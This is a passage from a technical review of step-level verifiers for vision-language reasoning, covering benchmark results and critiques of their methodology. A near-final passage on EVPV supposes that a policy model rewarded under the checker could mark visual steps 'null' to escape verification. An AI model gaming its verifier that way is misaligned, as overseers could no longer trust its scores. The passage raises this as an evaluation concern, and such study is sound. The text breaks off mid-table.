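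In the fourth row, a model trained to score steps chose better answers when it scored whole solutions, which weakens the case for step-level verification. Ong and colleagues found that averaging the step scores let too many bad solutions through, and they suspect this happened because the training data had too few wrong steps. In their tests, however, VisualPRM did about one point better with averaged step scores than with whole-solution scores, so the better method seems to depend on the verifier.

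Builders can avoid estimating labels by inserting the errors themselves. Gui and colleagues wrote a program that generates simple scenes of shapes, arrows and charts, so it has a complete record of what each image contains. For each scene, the program writes one correct solution and one with an inserted error, then works out whether each step is true. It produced about 1.67 million exact labels.

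The program also edits the images. Moving a square can make "E is left of R" false while "C points to D" stays true. The verifier is trained to score the first statement higher on the image where it is true, and to give the second about the same score on both. Each statement's wording is the same for both images, so the verifier has to use the picture to score the first one differently.

Training VisualPRM further on exact labels alone raised its macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench from 62.0 to 63.2, and the full method raised it to 66.2. In the 100-problem test described earlier, the share of visual pairs ranked correctly rose from 64% to 82%. On Gui and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy was 70.9% on new scenes but only 64.2% when the statements used unfamiliar wording, compared with 50% for guessing. Generated diagrams and template sentences also differ greatly from real-world inputs such as a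 photograph of two bottles.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

VisualPRM scores a step without writing anything about it. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier that first writes a short analysis of the image and the whole solution, then scores the steps one at a time. Its labels come from VisualPRM400K, but with two thresholds. A step is labelled wrong if its expected accuracy is 0.125 or lower and correct if it is 0.75 or higher, and the verifier does not learn from values in between.

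In the first stage of training, the verifier learned to imitate analyses that Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, wrote for 1,378 solutions containing 5,592 usable labels. Chen and colleagues accepted an analysis only if Kimi's verdicts matched every confident label. After up to three retries, 82.8% of solutions with only correct steps passed, compared with 46.8% of those with a step marked wrong. Some failures were formatting errors, but the gap suggests that Kimi's verdicts often differed from the labels on which steps were wrong. The second stage used reinforcement learning on 40,000 more solutions, with a reward based mainly on how well the verifier's scores matched the labels.

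The finished verifier had a macro-F1 of 69.2 with the written analysis and 65.5 without it. Writing the analysis raised the time per solution from 0.55 to 2.1 seconds. VisualPRM took 0.4 seconds. The first training stage alone gave a macro-F1 of 66.8. When Chen and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with more imitation, the score fell to 61.2, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But the imitation data for that comparison contained no written analyses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

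| Verifier | Where the step labels came from | Step-labelled solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' VisualPRM | At least one success in 16 continuations | 400,000 | 62.0 |
| Ong and colleagues' smaller verifier | Judge model | 290,000 | 61.9 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' Athena | Continuations on which a weak and a strong model agree | 5,000 | 65.9 |
| Gui and colleagues' RelPRM | Program-generated scenes, mixed with VisualPRM400K | 576,000, on top of VisualPRM's own training | 66.2 |
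| Chen and colleagues' VRPRM | Continuations, without the middle scores | About 41,000 | 69.2 |

The table can't be used to rank the labelling methods, because the verifiers started from different base models. Chen and colleagues used a newer base model than most, and they acknowledge that their comparison with VisualPRM is not controlled and that no human checked their labels.

A written analysis can explain the error in a step as well as mark the step wrong. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *GM-PRM*, had GPT-4o describe the purpose of each step, then judge separately whether the step matched the image and whether its logic was sound. GPT-4o also corrected the first wrong step. The researchers kept only examples where its judgments agreed with Monte Carlo labels, which left about 20,000, all on plane geometry and functions.

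On the bottle chain, a verifier trained this way should reject step 2 for contradicting the image and replace it with a statement that the glass cleaner contains ammonia. The policy model would then continue from the corrected step. When Zhang and colleagues used such corrections to produce half of the eight attempts at each problem, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose by 0.9 to 1.3 points across three policy models. They did not measure how often the separate verdicts on image and logic were right. GM-PRM stops at the first error, so it would not score step 4, the instruction to mix the bottles.

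## Checking claims against the image

A low score on a step can have three causes. The policy model may have misread the image, it may have read the image correctly but drawn a bad inference, or the verifier may have misread the image and rejected a sound step. High scores are ambiguous too. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which VisualPRM approves a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that isn't in the picture.

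In the bottle chain, steps 2 and 3 might both score 0.2, and the scores would not show that step 2 needs another look at the label while step 3 needs a fact about chemistry.

*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined by hand a sample of steps that VisualPRM had misjudged. In 20 of the 57 mistakes, VisualPRM had accepted a step that misread the image. In another 19, it had marked down an acceptable opening step, often one that only restated the question. These 19 mistakes probably come from its Monte Carlo labels, which penalise harmless first steps on hard questions, as in the letter example.

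The type of question doesn't reliably show whether an error came from seeing or reasoning either. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that four models had answered wrongly and gave each model one kind of help at a time. For help with seeing, a stronger model described the image without knowing the question, and the original model tried again with that description. For help with reasoning, the original model described the image and the stronger model answered from the description. Even on MathVista's mathematics questions, help with seeing corrected more errors for all four models. On MME, a general benchmark, help with reasoning did more for two Qwen models, and help with seeing did more for Gemma-3-27B. The method favours help with seeing, because it allowed two attempts, one with the description alone and one with the description and the image,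 while help with reasoning allowed only one. That bias doesn't explain why the models differed on MME.

### A checklist and a list of facts

Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), a method by Wang, Guan and colleagues, checks the visual premises separately from the reasoning. EVPV prompts the policy model to pair each step with one observable fact from the image, such as "The table entry in row 2, column B is 12", or to write "null" if the step doesn't need the image. These facts form a checklist.

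A second model, the extractor, reads the image and the question without seeing any solution. It lists, in a fixed format, the facts that matter for the answer, with a confidence for each. A fact can be a number (a length, an angle, a table entry), a relation (parallel, equal, greater than) or a structure (a cone on top of a cylinder). The extractor runs once per question, and the verifier reuses its list for every step of every solution.

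A program then compares each claim on the checklist with the extracted facts and gives it a support score *p* between 0 and 1. A numerical claim within 15% of the matching fact gets that fact's confidence as its score. A claim about a relation or structure gets the matching fact's confidence multiplied by the share of words the claim and the fact have in common. A claim of a recognised type with no matching fact gets 0, and a claim the program can't classify gets 0.5.

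These rules are loose in places. Reading a 55° angle as 50° would count as full agreement. The published formula for relations also ignores word order, so the claim "the left bar is greater than the right bar" would get as much support from a fact stating the reverse as from a matching fact. Gui and colleagues had found that VisualPRM was weak on this kind of error.

The supports combine into one reliability value, *r*, for the whole solution:

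*r* = exp[(1/*M*) × Σ log(ε + *p*)]

Here *M* is the number of claims, the sum runs over all of them, and ε is a constant (0.000001) that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Apart from ε, this is the geometric mean of the supports, the *M*th root of their product. One very low support lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average.

The last step converts reliability into a gate between 0 and 1:

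gate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−β(*r* − τ)])

The threshold τ is the reliability at which the gate equals 0.5, and the sharpness β controls how quickly the gate opens above that point. A judge, either a trained verifier or a prompted model, has already scored each step between −1 and +1. If a step has a claim on the checklist, EVPV multiplies its score by the gate. Steps marked "null" keep their scores.

### The gate applied to the two bottles

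The published fact format doesn't include product names or ingredients, so the program would probably fail to classify any claim about the bottles and would give each one a support of 0.5. Reliability would then be 0.5, and every visual step would lose half its score whether it was true or false.

Suppose a builder has extended the format to cover labels, and the policy model writes step 2 as two lines because EVPV allows one claim per step. The supports and the judge's scores below are invented.

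| Line | Support | Judge's score | Score after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left-hand bottle is bleach | 0.95 | +0.8 | +0.15 |
| The right-hand bottle is a glass cleaner | 0.90 | +0.8 | +0.15 |
| The glass cleaner contains no ammonia | 0.05 | −0.8 | −0.15 |
| The two products are compatible | No visual claim | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| The user should mix them | No visual claim | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The reliability is the cube root of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05, which is 0.35. An ordinary average would be 0.63. With the paper's default threshold of 0.5 and sharpness of 10, the gate is 0.18, which shrinks +0.8 to +0.15 and −0.8 to −0.15.

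The gate thus weakens correct rejections as well as mistaken approvals. The judge was right to reject the ammonia claim, but after gating, that claim looks almost neutral. The true claim about bleach is weakened just as much, because the whole chain shares one reliability value. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the next improvement would be a separate value for each step.

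Separate values would restore the line about bleach, but they wouldn't change the last two rows. Those lines make no visual claim, so they keep their full scores even though they depend on the misread label. As a result, the instruction to mix the bottles ties for the highest score in the chain. To prevent that, a builder would have to record which premises each step relies on and carry a premise's low reliability forward to the steps that depend on it.

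One bad premise also lowers the visual scores more in a short chain than in a long one. Under the published rules, a claim with no matching fact gets a support of 0, not 0.05. With that change, the reliability of the short bottle chain falls to 0.01 and its gate to less than 0.01. In a chain with 19 claims at 0.95 and one at 0, reliability is 0.48 and the gate is 0.44, roughly half what they would be without the misreading.

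The extractor can also close the gate by mistake. Human annotators checked its output for 534 images and found that 82% of the listed facts were right and that the lists contained 92% of the facts needed. Solutions in a related audit averaged about three visual claims each. If true claims go unmatched as often as the extractor misses a needed fact, and the misses are independent, a chain with three true claims would have at least one unmatched 23% of the time.

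### Where EVPV's gains come from

Multiplying a score by a number between 0 and 1 never changes its sign. A positive score stays positive, and a verifier that labels steps "right" or "wrong" by the sign will give the same labels with or without the gate. The gate can matter when a builder adds up scores to choose among several solutions, and EVPV does raise accuracy in that use. It can't explain the gains in step labelling on VisualProcessBench, where attaching EVPV improved all six judge models:

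| Judge model | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with EVPV | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.57 | 54.29 | +0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.22 | 59.26 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 | 68.64 | +1.51 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.77 | 64.91 | +2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.19 | 59.99 | +2.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.51 | 65.45 | +6.94 |

When Wang, Guan and colleagues attached EVPV, they also put the extracted facts into the judge's prompt. The gains must come from those facts, so they measure how much a judge improves when its prompt lists what the image shows.

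Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote the extractor's training examples, gained the most. The extractor has only 7 billion parameters and probably doesn't get more information from an image than Qwen3-VL-235B does. But the larger model was given the correct solution when it wrote the examples, so the extractor may have learned which facts matter. A judge might then benefit from having the relevant facts picked out, even if it could have read each of them from the image on its own.

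One result doesn't fit this account. When the researchers moved the gate's threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, macro-F1 ranged from 66.7 to 67.5, but a gate that preserves signs should leave macro-F1 unchanged. The differences may be noise between runs, or the code may do something that isn't in the formulas.

The researchers also removed or damaged parts of the input to their own trained verifier:

| What the verifier received | Macro-F1 | Change |
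|---|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.46 | |
| Image and a prose caption | 63.38 | −4.08 |
| Image only | 62.11 | −5.35 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.82 | −7.64 |
| Extracted facts only | 54.93 | −12.53 |
| Neither image nor facts | 48.23 | −19.23 |
| Image and a list with facts dropped | 35.77 | −31.69 |

Shuffled facts did more harm than no facts, so the verifier evidently relies on the list. It also needs the image, since removing that did more than twice as much harm as removing the facts. The last row is odd, because an incomplete list shouldn't be so much worse than an empty one. The verifier may treat the list as complete and reject any step whose fact is missing. A builder who copies this design could state in the prompt that the list may have gaps.

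The researchers also randomly altered a growing share of the fields in the facts, keeping everything else fixed. Macro-F1 fell steadily for every judge, though only slightly when few fields were altered. They present this as causal evidence that checking premises drives the gains. It shows that the judges rely on the facts in their prompts, but it does not show whether the checklist and the gate contribute to labelling.

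The checklist has its own weakness because the policy model fills it in. If the policy model had written "null" beside the ammonia line, reliability would have risen from 0.35 to 0.92, the gate would have opened almost fully, and the line would have kept whatever score the judge gave it. In the audit, human reviewers found that policy models had marked 5.9% of the steps that needed the image as not needing it. The rate was 10.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for a 38-billion-parameter one. None of these models had been trained to score well under EVPV, so the audit doesn't show what a model would do if it were rewarded for omissions. Wang, Guan and colleagues suggest having a separate system decide which steps depend on the image.

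### Asking about the image at each step

EVPV's extractor runs before the solution's claims are known, so a false step can't mislead it, but it may leave out a fact that a later step needs. Kuang and colleagues designed their verifier, TIM-PRM, to check the image as it reads each step. The verifier writes a short plan, and if the plan calls for visual evidence, it sends a question to another vision-language model that sees the image but not the solution. TIM-PRM then compares the answer with the step and gives a verdict.

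In one example, a step adds up a product's sales in four stores from a heatmap. The verifier sends a query for the four values and receives 119, 177, 116 and 159. It confirms that they match the values in the step and add up to 571.

The design depends on how the question is worded, because models tend to agree with what they have just read. Asking "Is the graph a parabola?" biases them towards yes. Kuang and colleagues instead train the verifier to ask "What is the shape of the graph?" and then compare the answer with the claim. For the bottles, a good question would be "What ingredients does the right-hand label list?"

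They tested the verifier in two sizes on VisualProcessBench, measuring how well it labelled steps and how well it found the first wrong one:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 on all steps | F1 for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM, 8 billion parameters | 55.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, no extra training | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM built on Qwen3-VL-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 61.1 | 17.2 |
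| TIM-PRM built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |

VisualPRM scored 55.9 here but 62.0 in its makers' own test, so small score differences between papers mean little. At the larger size, TIM-PRM's training and tool added only 0.6 points to the score for all steps. They helped more with finding the first error, although the score of 26.4 is still low.

Kuang and colleagues report no comparison between open and leading questions, so the idea behind the design remains untested. Their other experiments, on the smaller version, suggest that the training matters a lot. Most training solutions contained no errors, and giving the faulty ones ten times the weight raised macro-F1 from 56.7 to 60.3. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter model that answers the questions with a 2-billion-parameter one lowered the score only to 58.6, and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 60.7, slightly better than the largest.

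The larger TIM-PRM called its tool on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones, so it didn't check the image more often when a step was wrong. The researchers interpret the similar rates as a sign that the verifier checks the image when the task requires it.

Querying step by step takes more calls than extracting facts once. For eight solutions of ten steps each, a tool-call rate of 21% adds about 17 calls, while EVPV adds one extraction. Both methods also run the judge on all 80 steps.

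### Letting the checker abstain

TIM-PRM treats the answer to its question as fact, though the model that answers can also misread the image. In *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead check each claim with object detectors and depth estimates, and label it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. (They are not the group behind *Perception or Reasoning?*.) Their system checks four kinds of spatial claim: whether an object is present, where it is in the image, where it is relative to another object, and which of two objects is closer to the camera.

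Before using the evidence about an object, the system rates how far to trust it. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the object is in the image. The reliability of that estimate is

*R*(existence) = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

The score is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. The system requires a score of at least 0.75, so it accepts that an object is present only if *p* is at least 0.875, and that it is absent only if *p* is 0.125 or less. It treats anything in between as inconclusive.

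Location has a similar measure. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the detector's scores for the best and second-best places where the object might be, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

*R*(location) = the smaller of σ(*s*₁) and σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

If a step mentions "the bottle" and two bottles fit equally well, the difference is zero and the reliability can't exceed 0.5. Claims about depth have a third measure, which falls if the object's outline is small or if the estimated depth varies a lot within it. The combined reliability is a weighted geometric mean of the measures. The system judges a claim about position or relation only when every object involved is reliably present and has a combined reliability of at least 0.75. If an object is reliably absent, any claim about its position counts as contradicted.

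When the evidence is weak, this system returns "inconclusive" and leaves the chain unchanged. If it finds a contradiction, it sends the earliest one back to the policy model, which rewrites the chain from that point. EVPV, by contrast, gives a claim a support of 0 when its extractor overlooks something, the same as if the image had contradicted the claim.

Human annotators labelled 291 claims to test the system's verdicts. The system agreed with them on 94.85%, but most claims were true, and its F1 on contradicted claims was only 58.8. The published percentages imply that it correctly identified 10 contradicted claims and made 14 errors, either missing a contradicted claim or flagging one that wasn't contradicted. A builder who saw only the 94.85% agreement would badly overestimate how well the system catches errors.

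Correction still improved the answers, raising average accuracy across three models and five benchmarks from 61.3% to 68.9%. The reliability check contributed to this improvement. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.7% without correction and 66.9% with it, but 62.9% when the system acted on all its evidence, reliable or not. The full process took 2.8 times as long as answering once.

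The system's scope is narrow because it uses specialised tools. It could confirm that one bottle stands to the left of the other, but it cannot read an ingredient list, so it would not flag step 2.

### Marking the exact words that are wrong

The methods so far give a verdict on a step or a claim. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Perceval, a verifier trained to quote the exact phrases that contain a perceptual error. It reads the image and the whole response and checks each claim about the image. If it finds no errors, it states that the response is correct. Its training examples came from Qwen2.5-VL's responses, mostly to questions about finding objects in large photographs, in which a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the errors.

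Because Perceval flags exact phrases, a program can cut the response just before the first flagged phrase and let the policy model continue from there. If Perceval flagged "without ammonia" in step 2, the policy model would continue after "The bottle on the right is a glass cleaner". Min and colleagues allowed up to 16 rounds of cutting and continuing, and compared this with taking the most common of 16 answers. On V*, a test with 191 questions about small details in large images, cutting and continuing got 89.5% right and voting got 85.9%, a difference of seven questions. On BLINK, a broader test of visual perception, the scores were 49.5% and 48.4%. Unlike voting, cutting and continuing also requires running Perceval in every round.

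The researchers used the same phrases to adjust reinforcement learning. Ordinary training gives every word in a response the same credit *A*, which is positive if the response did better than others to the same question and negative if it did worse. For flagged words, they changed this to

adjusted credit = *A* − α|*A*|

With α at 0.1, a flagged phrase in a good response receives 0.9 times the normal credit, and one in a bad response receives 1.1 times the normal penalty. A false claim that leads to a right answer therefore still receives positive credit. On V*, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% without the adjustment, 83.3% with α at 0.1 (six more correct answers), and 78.5% with α at 0.3. Min and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.3 to the harmless words inside the flagged phrases, which also receive the penalty.

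This evidence for Perceval is indirect. It shows that acting on the flagged phrases helps the policy model a little, but it doesn't show how many of those phrases were wrong or how many errors Perceval missed.

### Testing a description without the picture

A chain can also fail by leaving something out. "The bottle on the right is a glass cleaner" is true and would pass a check on stated claims, but it omits the ingredient the answer depends on. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a description contains enough to answer the question. The policy model writes its descriptions of the image and its reasoning in separate blocks. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, then receives the question and the descriptions, but neither the image nor the reasoning. The description passes if this second model reaches the right answer.

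Three annotators judged whether 979 such descriptions contained enough information to work out the answer. The test agreed with their majority view 86.3% of the time. It rejected 90 descriptions that the annotators found sufficient and passed 44 that they found insufficient. Of all the descriptions it rejected, 23% were sufficient, but the text-only model had failed to reason from them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use the test result during training to adjust the penalty for wrong answers. If the final answer is wrong but the description passed, the error is probably in the reasoning, so they reduce the penalty on the descriptive blocks. If the description also failed, they increase it. A model trained this way scored 86.6% on V*, compared with 79.7% without the test and 83.1% when the test only gave a bonus and did not adjust the penalty. Removing the test changed scores on two reasoning benchmarks,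 MMMU and MathVista, by less than a point, which suggests that the test mainly improves visual perception.

A false description can still pass, because the text-only model can reach the right answer despite a false statement. An incomplete description can also pass. For example, if the description never mentions the ingredients, the model might still advise against mixing because it knows that many glass cleaners contain ammonia. The test gives one result for all the descriptive blocks together, so it doesn't show which one caused a failure. It also requires the right answer in advance, so it can be used in training but not to check a reply about a user's new photograph.

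## Checking claims against text and outside sources

The photograph of the two bottles can show that the glass cleaner contains ammonia but not what happens when ammonia mixes with bleach, so step 3, "These two products are compatible", needs evidence from elsewhere. A verifier checks such a claim in two stages. It finds passages that bear on the claim, in the user's text or an outside source, and then decides whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If no passage supports or contradicts the claim, the claim is unsupported.

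### Unsupported claims and false claims

Before searching, the verifier has to rewrite step 3 so that it makes sense on its own, because a search for "these two products" would find nothing useful. The chain describes the right-hand bottle as a glass cleaner without ammonia. If the verifier copies that description into its search, a warning about bleach and ammonia won't show whether the claim is true. If it uses the ingredients that the image check found, the same warning contradicts the claim. The image check should therefore run first, so that the verifier can use those ingredients in its search.

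Here are three invented search results for the corrected claim that bleach and an ammonia-based glass cleaner are compatible:

| What the passage states | Verdict | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach and ammonia react to form a toxic gas | Contradicted | Fails the step |
| Bleach loses strength in sunlight | Unsupported | Searches again, then marks the step unresolved |
| The two products can be combined safely | Supported | Passes the step |

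If a verifier counted the second passage as a contradiction, it would be right about step 3 only by luck, and it would also reject true claims whenever its search failed. If it counted the passage as support, it would accept a dangerous claim.

Fact-checking researchers already used these three verdicts before *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) applied similar labels to the steps of reasoning chains. The paper introduced REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 text-only chains with 3,360 steps. Annotators labelled each step for relevance to the question, then for whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared facts with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. They judged inferences in a separate task, because reading a source closely and following an argument can interfere with each other. In that task, they assumed that every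 stated fact was true.

Wikipedia fully supported 43.8% of the factual steps and left 38.6% unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true ones, the search found a relevant paragraph, but confirming the step required further knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search found the wrong paragraphs. A verifier that marked every unsupported step false would have mislabeled about half of them, or roughly a fifth of all the factual steps.

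The automatic verifiers of the time struggled with this distinction. The verifier that was best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step had a macro-F1 of 88.4, but its score fell to 55.0 when it also had to separate contradictions from missing evidence. Google's PaLM 2 had the best score on that second task, 70.7. Only about 6% of the pairs were contradictions, so a few mistakes on them could lower the macro-F1 a lot. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. People also found the labelling hard. In 18% of the chains, fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step.

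### Checking a step before the next one

REVEAL's annotators judged finished chains. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a verifier checks each step before the policy model writes the next. The task is to answer questions by combining facts from several of ten text passages. Each step must fit a single triple, meaning two things and the relation between them, which is how a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) stores information. One question asks for the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*. It needs two triples:

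1. *3000 Nights*, directed by, Mai Masri
2. Mai Masri, has nationality, Palestinian

A step passes only if the passages explicitly support both things it mentions and the relation between them. Otherwise the verifier returns an error type, a diagnosis and guidance on how to fix the step, and the policy model tries again, up to three times. The error types include "unsupported", "contradictory" and one for skipped links, such as giving the director's nationality before establishing who directed the film.

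The answer key for the *3000 Nights* question lists "Lebanon", although the supplied passage describes Masri as Palestinian. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to find questions whose passages didn't support the listed answer. The model flagged 3% to 14% of each dataset, including some sound questions, and they removed all the flagged questions before training and testing. Putting 5,300 of them back into the verifier's training data lowered answer accuracy by 2.6 points.

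They then tested five policy models on 3,000 questions. In the table, "self-check" means that the policy model reviewed its own steps.

| Policy model | No check | Self-check | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

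The average gain over no checking was 8.8 points before rounding. Self-checking made four of the five models worse. SAFE also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, but by less, raising its score from 86.7% to 90.0% on 300 questions.

The five models started 14 points apart and finished within 2 points of each other. Kwon and colleagues credit the external checking for this, but the verifier may be doing part of the solving, since its guidance can point to the correct next step. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4% with guidance, whether or not diagnosis was added, and 77.9% with diagnosis alone. These scores measure correct answers, not correct verdicts, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

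In a further experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to recognise the gap and write a search query. Three policy models averaged 44.9% when they answered from the incomplete passages and 85.8% when they also had the search results. This is strong evidence for searching again before failing a step. But every question in the test had a passage missing, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier would search when it already had enough evidence.

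### Citations to images and text

SAFE processes only text. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) handles questions with images by requiring the policy model to cite its evidence. One model writes search queries, and a search system finds passages in a local collection and on the web. The policy model then answers in steps, citing numbered passages and images. A matching program adds citations to uncited claims when it finds a good match.

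The verifier checks every citation for passages that don't support the claim, citation numbers that don't exist, and descriptions that contradict the image. For each failure, it records the claim, the problem, and what the evidence contains. It sends this record back to the query-writing model for a new search, with at most three attempts in total.

Rao and colleagues warn that the policy model and the verifier must receive identically numbered lists of evidence. Suppose the policy model cites passage 4 for the reaction between bleach and ammonia. If the verifier's list leaves out passage 2, its passage 4 will be a different text, perhaps about storing bleach. The verifier will mark a correct citation as invented and start a needless search. Rao and colleagues prevent this by applying the same filters and limits to both lists. A builder could also give every passage a permanent identifier.

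On 1,000 questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the policy model got 73.0% right by itself, 70.4% with search results and 87.1% with the full system. Better checking may not explain the whole 16.7-point gain over search alone. The verifier's decisions to accept or reject a response matched an automatically built reference only 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The verifier also gives its own answer and can override the policy model. It has 32 billion parameters and the policy model has 11 billion, so some of the gain may come from a larger model answering the question. The experiments didn't include the larger model alone.

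Many of the right answers also came with weak evidence. The retrieved passages supported only 40.8% of the factual sentences on ScienceQA. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions that the local collection barely covered, they supported 15.3%. Rao and colleagues report a "hallucination rate" of 59.2% for ScienceQA, which equals the share of sentences without support. The rate therefore seems to include true statements for which the search found no support.

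Their score for text citations does separate the three verdicts, giving 1 for support, 0.5 for an open result and 0 for a contradiction. But an average of 0.5 could mean that every passage was irrelevant, or that half supported their claims and half contradicted them, so a builder should report the three counts separately.

### Judging claims against scientific figures

Scientific papers are a harder test, because a claim may depend on both a figure and its caption. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 469,264 claims about figures from medical and other scientific papers. The supported claims come from the papers, and the false ones are altered versions of them, for example with a number changed or a finding moved to a neighbouring part of the body.

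They tested 12 models, most of them small. The best macro-F1 was 73.0 on medical claims, by GPT-4o-mini, and 68.1 on other sciences, by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Larger and newer models would probably do better. The type of alteration made a big difference to how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the medical claims:

| What changed in the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal swapped | 85.8 |
| Certainty of the diagnosis | 83.3 |
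| A number | 79.0 |
| The diagnosis | 74.8 |
| A description, such as "significant" to "minimal" | 74.8 |
| Location in the body | 61.6 |
| Direction of a comparison | 48.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 85.8 to 61.6, which leaves out the hardest type. The last row is probably based on only 56 claims, since all six models' scores in that category are multiples of 1/56. Still, the result fits Gui and colleagues' finding that VisualPRM was poor at judging relations in a picture.

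Some of the claims are also hard for people. When two experts judged the same claim without seeing the answer, they agreed 79.6% of the time on general science and 65.4% on medicine.

A model can reach a correct verdict without using the figure. On medical claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.4 with the figure and 68.1 without it, even though Ansari and colleagues had discarded claims that a model could verify from the caption alone. On general science claims, removing the figure lowered its score from 68.1 to 52.2. To avoid rewarding lucky verdicts during training, *Veri-R1* (2025) gives full credit for "support" or "refute" only if the model has also found all the necessary evidence.

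A model might detect a false claim from its altered wording alone. *SciClaimEval* avoids this problem by keeping the original claims and altering the figures and tables instead. All 11 multimodal models tested on it had particular difficulty with claims about figures. M2-Verify labels claims only as supported or refuted, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise missing evidence.

### Fixed rules and learned judges

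In some fields, a program can do part of the judging. Medical reviewers rate each clinical trial for risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a standard procedure for this. The reviewer answers set questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each of five kinds of bias, and the overall rating generally matches the worst of the five.

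Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, used this procedure to train a model with 7 billion parameters. A program compared each step with a reference and added up the credit:

total reward = Σ (*w*₁ × right question + *w*₂ × right answer) + credit for the right final rating

The sum runs over the steps, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are set in advance. On one set of Cochrane reviews, the model reached a macro-F1 of 76.7, compared with 70.2 when only the final rating was rewarded. On two other sets, the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points.

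The rule-based program compares answers without a learned judge and gives the same result every time, but it can't read a medical paper. A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, did that reading and wrote the reference answers for the steps. Pronesti and colleagues report a human check of those answers, but any mistake that remained became part of the standard.

Rules are useful for drawing the conclusion once a model has read the text. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer Cochrane's questions and give the ratings directly. A program then derived ratings from each model's answers. The direct ratings from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the derived ones 87.6% of the time, but all five ratings matched in only 46.8% of assessments.

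Most of this loss came from one kind of bias, departures from the planned treatment, where the match rate was 58.5%, though Huang and colleagues describe it as errors compounding over many steps. The other four match rates multiply to 81%. Accuracy rose by 2% to 24% when the program's ratings replaced the models' own. A builder with access to such rules should have the model answer the questions and the program derive the rating.

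This works only in fields where experts have already agreed on the questions, the permitted answers and the conclusion that each combination leads to. Computer code with tests and mathematics problems with known answers can also be checked automatically, but even there a rule can be too rigid and treat equivalent answers as different. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

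On general questions, rule-based verifiers do worse than model-based ones, though neither kind does well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a comparison with human labels in which a rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a model-based one 0.69. The score is the chance that a verifier ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

A rule could check step 3 of the bottle chain, because safety organisations publish charts of chemicals that react dangerously. A model would read the ingredients off the labels, and a program would look up the pair on a chart. Bleach and ammonia would fail the check. If a pair isn't on the chart, the program should return "unsupported", since a missing entry doesn't mean the mixture is safe.

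## Checking that each step follows from the ones before

A verifier can't confirm or refute step 4 of the bottle chain, "The user should mix them", directly from the photograph or a safety chart, but it can check whether the step follows from the earlier ones.

### Six ways a step can fail to follow

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions to text-only mathematics problems, then tested how well 14 open-source process reward models and a group of people could find them. The table below gives the study's scores, out of 100, alongside invented examples.

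| Failure | Example | Average of 14 verifiers | People |
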